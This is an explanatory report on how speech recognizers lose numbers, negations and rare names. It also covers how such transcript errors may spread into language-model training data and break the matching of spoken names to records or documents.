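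*VoiceCodeBench* (Baumgartner, Tai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often speech recognizers preserve exact values. Besimple AI employs the researchers and funded the study. They had 85 people read 300 invented workplace messages containing 1,482 values, and ran 19 recognizer setups on the recordings. A language model then judged whether each transcript contained enough to recover the exact value. It accepted a phone number without hyphens but rejected "500 micrograms" in place of "500 mg". People who checked 200 of its decisions agreed with all of them.

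Across all 19 setups, the recognizers preserved 93.7% of ordinary quantities (such as prices, percentages, measurements, dates and times) and 87.3% of identifiers (reference numbers, product codes and account numbers). The error rate was 12.7% for identifiers, about twice the 6.3% for quantities. Some of these errors may involve letters or dashes instead of digits, but the published totals don't separate them. One setup preserved only 33.9% of all values, which pulls both averages down.

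Errors add up within a recording as they do within an identifier. The best setup, OpenAI's gpt-live-transcribe, preserved 91.8% of the values, but with about five values per recording, it got every value right in only 68.7% of recordings. Deepgram's Nova-3 matched that 68.7% when it processed complete files, so its errors on Spanish prices may come from the language, the settings or the particular recordings, and don't show that it handles numbers badly in general.

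The setup with the lowest WER, 4.3%, ranked twelfth of 19 at preserving values. Across all the setups, the rank correlation between WER and values preserved was −0.28, where −1 would mean that setups with lower WER always preserved more values. The first version of the paper reported −0.73, but it covered 12 setups and its WER penalized correct numbers in the wrong format. The revision added setups and accepts either format, so it's unclear which change weakened the correlation.

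The readers in this test spoke deliberately, as if dictating, and re-recorded a message if they made a mistake. There is less evidence from real calls. *Auto Review* (2025) covers 9,456 phone calls about patients' insurance benefits, made in 2024. It focuses on the three fields that needed the most correction: the name of the insurance agent, the reference number and the group number. Between 10% and 13% of entries in these fields were wrong. These errors include mistakes by the software that picked the values out of the transcripts, so the recognizer's own error rate may be lower.

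### How a "not" disappears

Negation words are common, but many are short and unstressed, and English often shrinks "not" to a faint "n't" at the end of another word. *You don't understand me!* (2024), a comparison of recognizers on Swedish conversation, found that they often misrecognized one-syllable words, for both native and non-native speakers. Harrington and colleagues found that most of the wrong words in their British transcripts sounded like the right ones, and a sentence sounds very similar with or without its "n't".

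"Can" and "can't" are a well-known source of confusion. Many Americans don't fully pronounce the final *t* of "can't", so listeners rely mainly on the vowel, which is weak in "I can go" and full in "I can't go". A speaker who stresses "can" also gives it the full vowel, which makes the two hard to tell apart. Recognizers plausibly confuse them often, but no published study seems to have measured how often. German has a similar pair in *eine* ("a" or "one") and *keine* ("no" or "none"), which differ by one consonant.

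The decoder's knowledge of language gives little protection against dropped negations, because sentences usually remain grammatical without them. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a patient says "I don't see that larger circular rash", but the transcript reads "I see that larger circular rash", which records a symptom the patient denied as one they reported.

Missing a negation cue doesn't always reverse a statement's meaning. "No, I don't" contains two cues, and the answer is still negative if either is lost. A recognizer may also replace one cue with another, such as *nicht* ("not") with *nichts* ("nothing"). The share of cues missed is therefore higher than the share of statements reversed as a result.

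### Counting lost negations

The German interviews provide the most direct count of missed negations. Eight of the nine recognizers in the table missed between 6.8% and 13.0% of the negation cues, and Whisper large-v3 missed 23.9% on full recordings. Schrottenbacher and colleagues conclude that errors concentrate on short answers, number words and negation cues, but their figures support this less well for negation cues than for short answers and number words. WhisperX missed 6.8% of the negation cues and dropped or changed 6.6% of all spoken words. Canary has the widest gap among the eight, at 13.0% and 9.3%. Negation cues seem to be slightly harder than the average word, but much easier than number words.

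The researchers marked every negation in a sample of 1,422 sentences and found 342, in about a fifth of the sentences. At WhisperX's rate, about one sentence in 60 would lose a negation cue. This estimate leaves out negations that a recognizer adds where the speaker used none.

Jiang and colleagues counted the consultations in which the transcript reversed at least one medical finding, either from absent to present, such as "fever" for "no fever", or from present to absent. They used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe recordings of 272 simulated consultations in English, with actors or other stand-ins as patients. This happened in 19.1% of consultations when the recordings were clean. Adding other people's speech in the background raised the figure to 34.9% when it was faint and 51.1% when it was loud.

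The consultations last more than 11 minutes on average, so a recognizer has many chances to make at least one mistake in each, which may be why these percentages look worse than the German ones. If each consultation contained 20 findings that a recognizer could reverse, an error rate of about 1% per finding would affect 19% of consultations. Calculating the actual rate would require the real number of findings.

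Vosshenrich, Nesic and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the most common reporting errors through data mining*, compared 78,625 radiology reports from a Swiss hospital before and after senior doctors checked them. Junior doctors had dictated the reports in German to speech recognition software in 2017 and 2018. The senior doctors added or deleted *keine* ("no") about once in every nine reports and *eine* ("a") about once in every ten. Only "left" and "right" were changed nearly as often. Vosshenrich and colleagues attribute the *keine* and *eine* changes to the software confusing the two words. Some of these changes may not correct recognition errors, though, because a senior doctor might also add *keine* after reading the scan differently. The count also leaves out errors that the senior doctors missed.

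People can say no with a sound such as "uh-uh", which speech recognizers can miss. *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation*, a systematic review, describes a 2023 study in which two students re-enacted 36 doctor's appointments for Google's and Amazon's recognizers. The recognizers had ordinary WERs of 11.8% and 12.8%, but they got 94.7% and 98.7% of the medically meaningful sounds wrong. According to *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, they mostly dropped or distorted these sounds, which include "mm-hm" for yes and "uh-uh" for no. The figures cover sounds for both yes and no, so they don't show how often a "no" was lost. Newer recognizers may do better.

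These counts cover two languages and use different units, so the frequency of negation errors remains poorly measured. Much of the other evidence comes from experiments in which researchers delete a negation on purpose and measure the effect, as Lu and colleagues did with their 19-word messages. Schrottenbacher and colleagues ran a larger test of this kind on 486 lines from the interviews. They deleted either the negation cue or a random other word and measured the change in meaning on the semantic distance scale. Deleting the cue caused more than twice as much change on average, but in 20% of the lines the lost negation scored as the smaller change. Such a test can show how serious a lost negation is by a particular measure, but not how often recognizers lose one.

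## What do language models learn from faulty transcripts?

Language models also train on transcripts, errors included. Adding transcripts to the training data usually maintains or improves their test scores, but those scores don't measure whether a model has learned the wrong name for a little-known scientist. No published experiment appears to have traced a language model's false statement to a speech recognition error. The argument that such errors can cause false statements is based on how training works and on experiments with deliberately planted errors.

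### From recordings to training text

In April 2024 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had used up the reputable English text on the internet and built Whisper to get more text from YouTube videos. People with knowledge of the work said that a team transcribed more than one million hours of video and that OpenAI used the text to train GPT-4. Five people said that Google also transcribed YouTube videos for its models. Google replied that its agreements with YouTube creators allowed it to train on some of their content. OpenAI said that each of its models has its own data set.

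A million hours of speech is roughly ten billion words, at about 10,000 words an hour. The largest training collections in the Times report held about three trillion words, so the transcripts would supply about one word in 300. That is too little to spoil a model's spelling of famous names, but transcripts could supply nearly all the text about people whom others discuss aloud and seldom write about.

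The figure of 10,000 words an hour comes from SPoRC, a collection of 1.1 million transcripts of English podcast episodes from May and June 2020. Litterer, Jurgens and Card built it for social science and describe it in *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus* (2024). To save time, they transcribed the episodes with Whisper Base, the small model that got nearly half of the San Francisco street names wrong. Software then picked out 535,000 guest names from the episode descriptions and the first 350 words of each transcript. The names in the descriptions are probably right because someone typed them, but a name that occurs only in the transcript has whatever spelling Whisper gave it.

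Models that process video also learn from captions. *MERLOT* (Zellers, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on six million YouTube videos with automatic transcripts and no human labels. The model had to match frames with the words spoken around them, put shuffled frames in order and fill in hidden words. A model learns little from filling in "umm", so half the time the researchers hid one of the words that a language model had weighted most heavily. These are often the names of objects on screen. If a caption has one of these emphasized words wrong, the model is trained to predict the wrong word.

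In *LiveCC*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to comment on video in real time by having it predict the captions a few words per frame. They found YouTube's captions generally poor, with no punctuation and frequent garbled characters, but plentiful and cheap enough for pretraining. They pretrained on five million clips, then transcribed 526,000 clips again with a better recognizer for the final stage of training.

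### What the filters remove

All three projects filtered their data, mostly by removing text that looks wrong or video that shows little. Such filters can miss plausible errors, such as YouTube's captioning of the radio producer Candice Wang as "Candace Wong".

| Filter | What it removes | Why "Candace Wong" passes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text (Litterer and colleagues) | Episodes in which one four-word sequence makes up more than 5% of all four-word sequences | The name occurs only a few times |
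| Language check (Chen and colleagues) | Captions that a classifier is less than 90% sure are English | It looks like an English name |
| Speech rate (Chen and colleagues) | Clips with fewer than one or more than four words per second | The number of words stays the same |
| Text loss (Chen and colleagues) | Clips whose words a language model finds too easy or too hard to predict | One name barely changes the average |
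| Talking heads (Chen and colleagues) | Videos of people who just talk to the camera | The filter uses only the picture |
| Category and thumbnail (Zellers and colleagues) | Game commentaries, and videos whose thumbnail probably shows no objects | The filter doesn't use the words |

The repetition filter removed about 11% of the podcast data. It targets a known fault in Whisper, which sometimes repeats a phrase many times during silence, music or a switch between languages. A half-hour episode, the median length, has about 5,000 words, so the filter would drop it only if a single sequence occurred about 250 times. Litterer and colleagues also checked more than 100 segments by hand and found invented text in one.

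The text-loss filter comes closest to judging the words themselves. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens:

loss = −(1/n) ∑ᵢ ln p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Chen and colleagues kept clips with an average loss per token between 1.5 and 6.5, which corresponds to typical token probabilities between 22% and 0.15%. Text below that range is so predictable that the video adds nothing, and text above it is often badly transcribed. A one-minute clip has roughly 200 tokens, so a misheard name that added 10 to the total loss would raise the average by only 0.05, while the accepted range is 5 wide. Many misheard names would instead lower the loss, and the faulty transcript can then score slightly better than a correct one, because recognizers favor common words and a common name is easier to predict than a rare one.

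None of these filters compares the words with the recording, and tests can have the same gap. Chen and colleagues evaluated their model's sports commentary against a speech recognizer's transcript of the original commentators. Annotators checked that each event lasted more than ten seconds, showed sport in progress and had words that mostly matched the picture. The criteria did not cover the spelling of players' names, so a model that repeated the recognizer's misspelling of a name would match the reference.

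### A famous name and an obscure one

A hypothetical example, with invented names and counts, shows when such an error could matter. In training, a language model adjusts its probabilities to fit the text. Other things being equal, the probability of each spelling of a name moves toward that spelling's share of the mentions:

p(spelling) ≈ mentions with that spelling / all mentions of the person

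Suppose a famous seismologist's name appears 100,000 times in newspapers, books and encyclopedias, always spelled correctly, and 2,000 times in transcripts, where recognizers get it wrong 40% of the time. Then 800 of the 102,000 mentions, or 0.8%, are misspelled, and the model will almost always write the name correctly.

Suppose Ineke Daalhuis, another seismologist, has been a guest on five podcasts and appears nowhere else in the training data. The hosts say her name 12 times. If the recognizer gets it right three times and wrong in nine different ways, such as "Inneke Dollhouse" and "Anna K. Dallas", the correct spelling is still the most common, with only three mentions. If it instead writes "Anika Dalhouse" ten times and the correct name twice, the wrong name has 83% of the mentions. Everything else in those sentences may be true. The model could learn that Anika Dalhouse studies earthquakes,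 and be able to tell a user almost nothing about Ineke Daalhuis.

Ten mentions may be close to the minimum for learning a fact. *Under the Influence* (2026), which evaluates methods for tracing a model's knowledge to its training text, tests only facts whose two entities occur together at least ten times in the training data. It assumes, without having measured a threshold, that fewer occurrences give the model too little evidence. A model may also forget facts it has learned. In *LMEnt* (2025), a model with about a billion parameters learned some facts and forgot others throughout pretraining.

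If the threshold is roughly right, the model would not learn about Daalhuis from the nine scattered misspellings, but it could learn something false from the ten identical ones. Random recognition errors would then reduce the evidence for a true fact, while consistent errors would supply evidence for a false one.

### Random and consistent errors

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a small related experiment. Its synthetic world has 50 entities and 15 rules that determine their facts, and half of the training statements are false. When the false statements were random, the trained model favored the true statement in 57.7% of true-false pairs. When they followed a consistent pattern, it did so in 46.6%, no better than guessing. The model had nothing outside the text to check against, so a consistent falsehood was as easy to learn as the truth. The experiment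 supports the idea that models learn consistent errors more readily than random ones. It is weak evidence of how large the difference is, because the synthetic world is tiny and most transcripts contain a much smaller share of errors.

*DATE-LM* (2025) planted errors in question-and-answer data about 20 real entities, replacing each entity with the same wrong one in half of its training examples. A language model of about one billion parameters learned some of these errors. After training, it gave the planted wrong answer to about 9% of test questions and the right answer to about 29%. The model's earlier training on ordinary text probably helped it get the right answers, but it would not help with an obscure podcast guest.

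It's unclear whether recognizers more often get a name wrong in varied ways or repeat the same mistake. The British transcripts that Harrington and colleagues checked had several different wrong versions of "Bradford", which looks like varied error. But recognizers are consistently biased toward common words, so one that has rarely encountered "Daalhuis" may replace it with the same similar-sounding word each time. A single company's recognizer also captions a very large number of YouTube videos. No study seems to have counted how often one recognizer repeats the same wrong spelling across different recordings of a name.

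### The nearest traced case

Researchers have traced a similar error into language models, though it began with scanned pages. According to Gizmodo, software that digitized two papers from the 1950s misread the column layout and joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from another, producing "vegetative electron microscopy", which has no scientific meaning. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" also look similar, so a translation error could turn "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, into the same phrase, according to an article from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research center on automated decision-making. The phrase appears in 22 papers, according to the same article, and the researchers found it in the output of language models by probing the models and searching their training data.

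The phrase resembles the second version of the Daalhuis story because the wrong words are always the same. The phrase also spread through published papers, so the scanning error alone doesn't explain how often models saw it. Nobody seems to have traced a speech recognition error in the equivalent way, by finding a known error in a model's training data and showing that the model states it as fact because of that text.

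### Training on transcripts as a whole

Experiments have mostly measured whether transcript text helps a model overall. In an early large experiment, *ASR-Generated Text for Language Model Pre-training Applied to Speech Tasks*, Pelloin, Dary and colleagues (2022) transcribed 350,000 hours of French television and radio into 3.5 billion words, or 19 gigabytes of text. The recognizer's WER was between 9% and 12% on three test sets. The researchers used the text to train new versions of FlauBERT, a French language model originally trained on 71 gigabytes of text, mostly web pages.

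The gains on three tasks were small:

- In telephone requests for hotel bookings, the error rate for identifying details such as the room type fell from 12.4% to 12.0%, well within the margin of error of about 0.7 points.
- In sorting television news items by topic, the score rose from 0.809 to 0.824, where 1 is perfect.
- In analyzing sentence structure, accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.7%. Adding a period to the end of each utterance brought the original model to 87.5%, so most of this gain seems to come from practice with unpunctuated text.

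The third task also contains the most direct evidence that a recognizer's gaps pass into a language model. The recognizer could write only the 160,000 words in its vocabulary. On words outside that vocabulary, accuracy fell by 11.5 points for the original model, to about 74.1%, and by 14.0 points for the model trained only on transcripts, to about 73.7%. The transcript-trained model lost its lead on these words, which its training text could not contain. However, the task measures grammar rather than facts, and newer recognizers build words from pieces, so they can write any name, though not necessarily the right one.

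PodGPT, from Boston University, is a more recent example. In *New AI Model PodGPT Blends Research and Podcasts for Smarter Health Answers*, Smillie (2025) describes how the team transcribed more than 3,700 hours of science and medicine podcasts, trained a language model on the text and tested it on subjects including biology, mathematics and medicine. Smillie reports a clear improvement but gives no figures. At 10,000 words an hour, the podcasts would contain about 37 million words, around 1% of the French collection. These tests mostly cover widely documented knowledge, so a model could learn the wrong names for podcast guests and still score higher.

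### Talks rewritten as questions and answers

A developer can also have a language model turn the transcript into question-and-answer pairs and train on those instead. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, tested a working pipeline of this kind at their company, Flitto. The company's own recognizer transcribed 40 Korean conference sessions, 19 on medicine and 21 on finance, and a language model wrote the pairs.

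In the optional transcript rewrite, a language model corrects the transcript before the pairs are written, using two commercial recognizers' transcripts of the same audio and a list of official spellings. In the optional pair filter, language models remove duplicates, score the finished pairs, and reword or drop the weak ones. Using both steps, either one alone, or neither produced four corpora of about 2,600 to 2,800 pairs each.

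Shin and Kim then measured how useful each corpus was when a model could look things up in it. Six open models with 2.4 to 9 billion parameters answered 115 questions about the sessions. For each question, the model received the three most similar pairs from the corpus. Two language models graded the answers as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0).

| Corpus | Experts' quality score, 1 to 5 | Accuracy |
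|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.231 |
| Pairs from the wrong field | – | 0.100 |
| Neither step | 3.36 | 0.767 |
| Transcript rewrite only | 3.46 | 0.706 |
| Pair filter only | 3.46 | 0.785 |
| Both steps | 3.58 | 0.748 |

Each of the four corpora greatly improved answers. Pairs from the wrong field made answers worse than having no pairs, so the gain came from the content rather than the extra text. The differences among the four corpora were small and didn't follow the quality scores. Six experts and four language models all rated the corpus with both steps highest, but it was no more useful than the corpus with neither.

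The transcript rewrite, meant to repair recognition errors, lowered accuracy by 0.061 and nearly doubled the cost of processing a session. Shin and Kim can't say why accuracy fell, because changing the transcripts also changed the pairs generated from them. Only 1.3% of the pairs in the rewritten corpus had a question that also appeared in the original one. The 0.061 figure excludes 48 of their 163 questions, which they removed because the wording of the reference answers favored one corpus or another. On the full set, the drop was only 0.007.

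To see whether the recognizer mattered, they replaced the company's transcripts with ones from Whisper Medium. The two sets differed considerably, with a word error rate of 21% to 37% between them and a character error rate of 8% to 15%. The character error rate is the fairer figure for Korean because one wrong character makes a whole word wrong. The company's transcripts did better by 0.009 with both steps off (95% interval −0.016 to 0.035) and worse by 0.001 with both on. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

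This comparison is weaker than the others because it uses only 33 questions. Before the wording rule excluded ten, the company's transcripts had a clear advantage of 0.045 on all 43 expert-written questions. Shin and Kim attribute most of that advantage to reference answers that shared wording with the company's transcripts. They may be right, but a question could also favor the better transcript because its answer depends on a correctly spelled name or drug. The rule would then remove the questions on which recognition errors matter most.

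Shin and Kim think the cleaning steps had a small effect because recognition errors rarely survive when a language model writes the pairs. Two models checked 10,695 pairs for answers that were transcription noise instead of real content, and flagged 35 and 13 of them, about 0.4% in total. This is good evidence that garbled text disappears in the rewriting, but weaker evidence that plausible errors do, because "Anika Dalhouse studies earthquakes" reads as real content. A separate check for factual soundness rejected 1,029 pairs, nearly 10%. Some of these may contain recognition errors and others mistakes by the model that wrote them, but Shin and Kim do not sort them by cause. Independent raters also agreed with only 39 and 47 of a sample of 60 rejections.

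Shin and Kim note that their audio was clean because they recorded the sessions with their own equipment, and that noisier recordings could reverse the result for the rewrite. They did not test pretraining, the stage at which language models take in most of their text, but they did fine-tune two families of models on the pairs. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by 1.6 points on average, with no reliable difference between the corpora. The pairs helped a model that could look them up, but this brief training on them did not help.

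### Recognizers that train on other recognizers

Speech recognizers produced many of the transcripts on the web, and new recognizers train on them. A pseudo-label is a machine-made transcript that a developer treats as correct in training. Pseudo-labels are inexpensive and often useful, but a recognizer trained on them can learn the earlier system's mistakes, and its own transcripts may then become training text for the next recognizer.

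In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) measured how much poor transcripts in a large training set harm a speech recognizer. They collected three million hours of English audio with 17 million transcripts from the public internet, then trained the same small 39-million-parameter recognizer on differently filtered versions of the data. They averaged the error rates over 14 test sets of short recordings.

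| Training data | Hours | WER |
|---|---|---|
| English audio and text, no quality filter | 2.01 million | 37.2% |
| Without transcripts mostly in capitals or in lower case | 1.37 million | 32.4% |
| Without transcripts that repeat lines | 1.21 million | 22.7% |
| Without repeated lines or mostly capitals | 1.14 million | 21.9% |
| Without transcripts that differ greatly from a machine transcript | 0.91 million | 20.7% |

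Removing more than half the data cut the error rate by almost half. A recognizer with 769 million parameters, trained on the final selection of one million hours, had a word error rate of 12.8%, compared with 12.4% for the Whisper model of the same size.

Ngo and colleagues looked for transcripts in a single case and transcripts with repeated lines because both are typical of recognizers. Whisper writes capitals and punctuation, so checking for a single case is of little use against its transcripts. The last filter in the table uses the audio indirectly, by comparing each uploaded transcript with a machine transcript of the same recording. It drops the upload if the WER between them is above 50% for the whole document, or 70% for a segment. This catches transcripts that belong to another video, but one wrong name raises the WER far too little to trigger the filter. An upload copied from the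 same recognizer's output would match it perfectly, errors included.

Training a recognizer on its own output can make it much worse. In *Refining Transcripts With TV Subtitles by Prompt-Based Weakly Supervised Training of ASR* (Zhao and Van Hamme, 2025), Whisper Large V3 transcribed 760 hours of Flemish television and was then trained on those transcripts. Its word error rate rose from 13.1% to 21.5%. More than 80% of the errors were missing words, often whole utterances or their beginnings, and they were worst in recordings where the original transcript was already missing the beginning. Training had reinforced the model's tendency to omit speech. Whisper Medium, a weaker model, improved from 18.8% to 13.1% after training on the same transcripts, because they were better than its own.

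Subtitles reduced the errors that the recognizer reinforced by training on its own transcripts. They are a poor transcript of what people say, with a WER of 34.3%, but people write them and they often include the names. When Zhao and Van Hamme gave the recognizer subtitles as a hint while still training it on the machine transcripts, the large model's WER fell to 11.4%. Its error rate on words that occurred fewer than ten times in the training data was initially 29.7%, rose to 31.9% after training on its own transcripts, and fell to 24.2% with the subtitles. The subtitles helped little on words absent from the training data, where the error rate stayed near 70%.

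In *From Weak Labels to Strong Results*, Attia, Demszky and colleagues (2025) deliberately damaged the TED talk transcripts used to train a recognizer that spells out words letter by letter and has no language model of its own. In the milder version, each word had a 20% chance of becoming a misspelling or a similar-sounding word, and smaller chances of being dropped or repeated. Even when every training sentence was damaged this way, WER rose only from 7.4% to 9.7%. In the severe version, every word in a damaged sentence was misspelled or missing. WER rose to 46.7% when half of the sentences were damaged this way, and to 80.4% when all of them were.

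The recognizer could recover from the milder damage because most occurrences of any word were still correct, as most mentions of the famous seismologist were. The severe version had more wrong words, but Attia and colleagues did not vary whether a word was always wrong in the same way, so the experiment does not show how much the consistency of errors matters.

They then used recordings of American elementary school mathematics lessons, with about 5,000 hours of loose transcripts that people had made for other purposes. A recognizer trained on those transcripts alone had a WER of 36.2%, while one trained on ten hours of accurate transcripts had a WER of 21.1%. Adding 40 hours of pseudo-labels to the ten accurate hours lowered the WER to 17.5%, whereas pseudo-labels had harmed the large Flemish model, which had no accurate transcripts. Training on the loose transcripts first and the accurate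 ones afterward gave the lowest WER, 16.5%.

Transcribers left the names of all pupils and teachers out of the loose transcripts to protect their privacy. In one recording a teacher says "Faithful, you have to stay there", apparently to a pupil. The recognizer trained only on those transcripts transcribed this as "You have to stay there."

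## What happens when a misheard name must be matched to a record or document?

Many programs look up a spoken name instead of relying on what a language model learned in training. An office assistant searches the staff directory for a colleague, a music player searches its catalog for a song, and a question-answering system searches a collection of documents. Entity linking is the task of matching a name in a text to the right record in a database. A misheard name can make it fail in several ways, and the most damaging seems to be that the right record never reaches the shortlist the program chooses from.

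### One name, from transcript to record

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant to call Gaurav Sharma, and the recognizer writes "call quarter shawarma". Raghuvanshi, Embar and colleagues (2019) report this error in *Entity resolution for noisy ASR transcripts*. They built such an assistant at Cisco for a directory of about 100,000 employees. The assistant has to find the name in the transcript, list the records that might match it, and choose one.

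A general program for finding names would probably miss "quarter shawarma" because the words normally refer to a fraction and a sandwich. The Cisco assistant had an advantage because it handled only a few kinds of request. It learned from the surrounding words, which recognizers usually get right, that whatever follows "call" is probably a person.

The assistant can't compare a misheard name in detail with 100,000 records, so a fast test first picks a shortlist. If the test compares spelling, "quarter shawarma" is closer to "Carter Warmac" than to the correct name, "Gaurav Sharma". Gaurav Sharma's record may then be left off the shortlist, and no later step can recover it.

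Even if Gaurav Sharma is on the list of candidates, Carter Warmac may score higher, and the assistant then calls the wrong person. Calling the wrong person does more harm than finding no match, because an assistant that finds no match can ask the caller to repeat the request. Wrong calls are especially likely when a recognizer replaces a rare name with a common one. "Call Nguyen" can become "Call Newman", and if the company employs a Newman, the assistant finds a perfect match and no sign of an error.

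### Finding the name

Named entity recognition is the task of marking the names in a text, usually along with dates and amounts, and labeling each by type. Szymański, Augustyniak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Aren't We NER Yet?*, studied how well it works on spontaneous speech. They trained a model on a collection of news, web text and conversation and scored it by F1, which combines precision P (the share of marked entities that are right) and recall R (the share of real entities found):

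F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model scored 0.83 on new text from the same collection, but 0.51 on telephone conversations and 0.37 on companies' earnings calls, although the transcripts of both were correct. Names are therefore hard to find in conversation even without recognition errors.

The researchers then ran Microsoft's recognizer on the earnings calls and sorted the results by the kind of error in each entity. The model's labels were right for 63% of entities with no word errors, 18% of those where the recognizer had replaced a word, and 7% of those where it had added one. No label was fully right when the recognizer had dropped a word. The name "Shuang Liu" became "strong will", and the model did not label it as a person. Errors also created names. "Perishables" became "paris rivers", which the model labeled as a place, and "now" became "tina", which it labeled as a person. A program that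 links every labeled name to a record could then link to the record of someone nobody mentioned.

Some of the counted errors may be correct answers. In one printed example, the correct transcript labels "jj bistricer", the name just before the words "chief operating", as an organization. The model labeled it a person, which looks right but is counted as an error.

Later work has tried to find names directly in the audio. *I've Heard of You!* (2024) reports that existing methods of this kind fail on names absent from their training data. It addresses this by writing sentences around a list of names and training on synthetic speech of those sentences, similar to how Zhou and colleagues trained Whisper to recognize street names.

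In *TED-EL* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024), people marked 65,873 names and terms in 2,351 TED talks and matched them to Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. The most accurate system used a recognizer that brackets each name as it transcribes, and reached an F1 of 60.68%. That score covers transcription, marking and matching, so a mistake in any of them lowers it.

### Spelling, sound and meaning

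Programs can compare a misheard name with a list of records by spelling, by sound, or by the distance between vectors that represent meaning. Each method works for some errors but not others.

Comparing names by spelling means counting the letters, short runs of letters or whole words they share. This can match "Ashley" to "Ashlee", but it doesn't handle errors that keep the sound and change the letters. The chatbot in *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) looked up phrases in a list of the wordings Wikipedia articles use to link to each subject. When the recognizer transcribed the film title *Ford v Ferrari* as "four v ferrari", the lookup failed because no article uses that phrase as a link. The 2022 version of *Neural Generation Meets Real People* added a comparison by sound.

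Double Metaphone, a common way to compare sounds, uses a set of rules to reduce a word to a short code, mostly for its consonants. "Sharma" and "shawarma" both become XRM, so comparing codes finds the surname when comparing spellings did not. But "quarter" and "Carter" both become KRTR, so the first name still matches the wrong person, and every other Sharma in the company matches the surname equally well.

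The code also comes from the transcript, not the recording, so it can't restore a sound that the recognizer dropped, as when "Mahojwal" became "my jaw". Matching by sound also ignores whether the result makes sense. *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech* (2025) gives an example from a lecture in which matching by sound alone turned the anthropologist's name, "margaret mead", into "margaret mit". A language model that was also given the context wrote the name correctly.

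Vector similarity compares meanings, much as semantic distance does for whole transcripts. The program picks the record whose vector b points in the direction closest to that of the query's vector a:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Vector models, which compare text by meaning, can match "cabbage salad" to "cole slaw", though the two share few letters. When a name is misheard, however, they match the meaning of the wrong words. *Evaluating Pretrained Transformer Models for Entity Linking in Task-Oriented Dialog* (Jayanthi, Embar and Raghunathan, 2021) gives the example of "Liz Laub", which a recognizer wrote as "this loud". BM25, a spelling-based method, chose "Cloud Hu", which contains the letters of "loud". One vector model chose "Riley Rant", presumably because a rant is loud.

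On the full set of misheard names, BM25 ranked the right person first 52.3% of the time. The best vector model did so 44.9% of the time, and BERT, a general language model not trained for this kind of comparison, 5.7%. Averaged over five data sets, including the misheard names, the best vector model scored 53.4% and BM25 42.4%. These models are from 2021 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but they would still have only the misheard words as input.

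Raghuvanshi and colleagues added the kinds of evidence one at a time to measure how much each helped. They collected 2,915 recordings of people asking to call an employee and transcribed them with Google's recognizer, which had a word error rate of 86% on the names.

| Evidence used | Right person ranked first | Right person in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| + sound | 25.5% | 34.7% |
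| + the other transcripts in the n-best list | 32.6% | 45.4% |
| + whom the caller usually contacts | 50.8% | 62.7% |

Matching by sound more than doubled the success rate. The n-best list also helped, because a rare name missing from the top transcript sometimes appears in a lower-ranked one. The 10% for matching by spelling is far below Jayanthi and colleagues' 52.3% for BM25, but the two tests used different names and lists, so the figures aren't comparable.

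The largest single gain came from knowing the caller's usual contacts. This put the right person first in 76.5% of calls within a team, but in only 28.1% of calls to an unfamiliar department, which is lower than the 32.6% for an unidentified caller. Like the decoder's knowledge of common words, contact history helps with likely requests and hurts with unlikely ones. The 50.8% in the table gives equal weight to four situations, so an assistant that people use mostly to reach their own teams would do better.

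Voice assistants can also learn to compare names letter by letter. Muralidharan, Moniz and colleagues (2020), in *Noise Robust Named Entity Understanding for Voice Assistants*, did this at Apple with about 600,000 Siri requests, and their system could match "Carla Cabello" to the singer Camila Cabello. The comparison raised matching F1 by 2% to 4% (relative to the earlier score) on requests about music, films and television, and by about 10% on the requests that contained a recognizer or user mistake. The researchers had removed requests with rare words or personal contacts for privacy, so the data leaves out many of the hardest names.

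Newer systems combine these signals. *RECOVER* (2026), a method for correcting names in transcripts, scores each known phrase by a weighted sum of exact word matches, similar spelling and similar sound. The longest list in its tests has 6,198 phrases, a small fraction of Cisco's directory.

### When the right record never makes the list

Benton and Dredze (2015), in *Entity Linking for Spoken Language*, measured the shortlist of candidate entries separately from the final choice. They had annotators match 2,140 mentions of people in American broadcast news to one of 818,741 entries based on Wikipedia, or mark them as having no entry. They then ran the same matching program on the correct transcripts and on the output of two speech recognizers, which had overall word error rates of 51% and 71%, very high by current standards.

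Spelling-based matching was right 77% of the time on the correct transcripts, 55% with the better recognizer and 48% with the worse one. These figures overstate how well the program matched names, because 41% of the mentions had no entry, and a program that always answered "no entry" would have been right about that often.

Most of the drop occurred because the right entry was often missing from the shortlist, which could hold up to 1,000 entries. For people who had an entry, the right one reached the list 87% of the time with the correct transcripts, 47% with the better recognizer and 13% with the worse one. When the right entry was on the list with both the correct transcript and the better recognizer's version of a mention, the program chose it 82% of the time with the correct transcript and 76% with the recognizer's. The words around the name also contained many errors, but these did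 little harm once the right entry was on the list.

Adding sound codes raised accuracy with the better recognizer from 55% to 61%, and evidence about alternative words in the context raised it to 63%. Comparing sounds let the program match "Georgia the Books" to George W. Bush. Today's recognizers make far fewer errors overall, but they still replace rare names with common ones, so misheard names probably still limit matching for little-known people.

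### Searching documents with a misheard question

A question-answering system often has to find documents without a list of names. In retrieval-augmented generation, it searches for relevant passages and gives the best ones to a language model. A wrong word in the question can make the search return the wrong passages.

Sidiropoulos, Vakulenko and Kanoulas (2022), in *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval*, used a speech synthesizer to read out questions people had typed into Google, then transcribed the audio. Vector search found a passage containing the answer among its top five results for 66.3% of the original questions and 41.9% of the transcripts. Keyword search with BM25 was no safer, falling from 40.9% to 23.3%.

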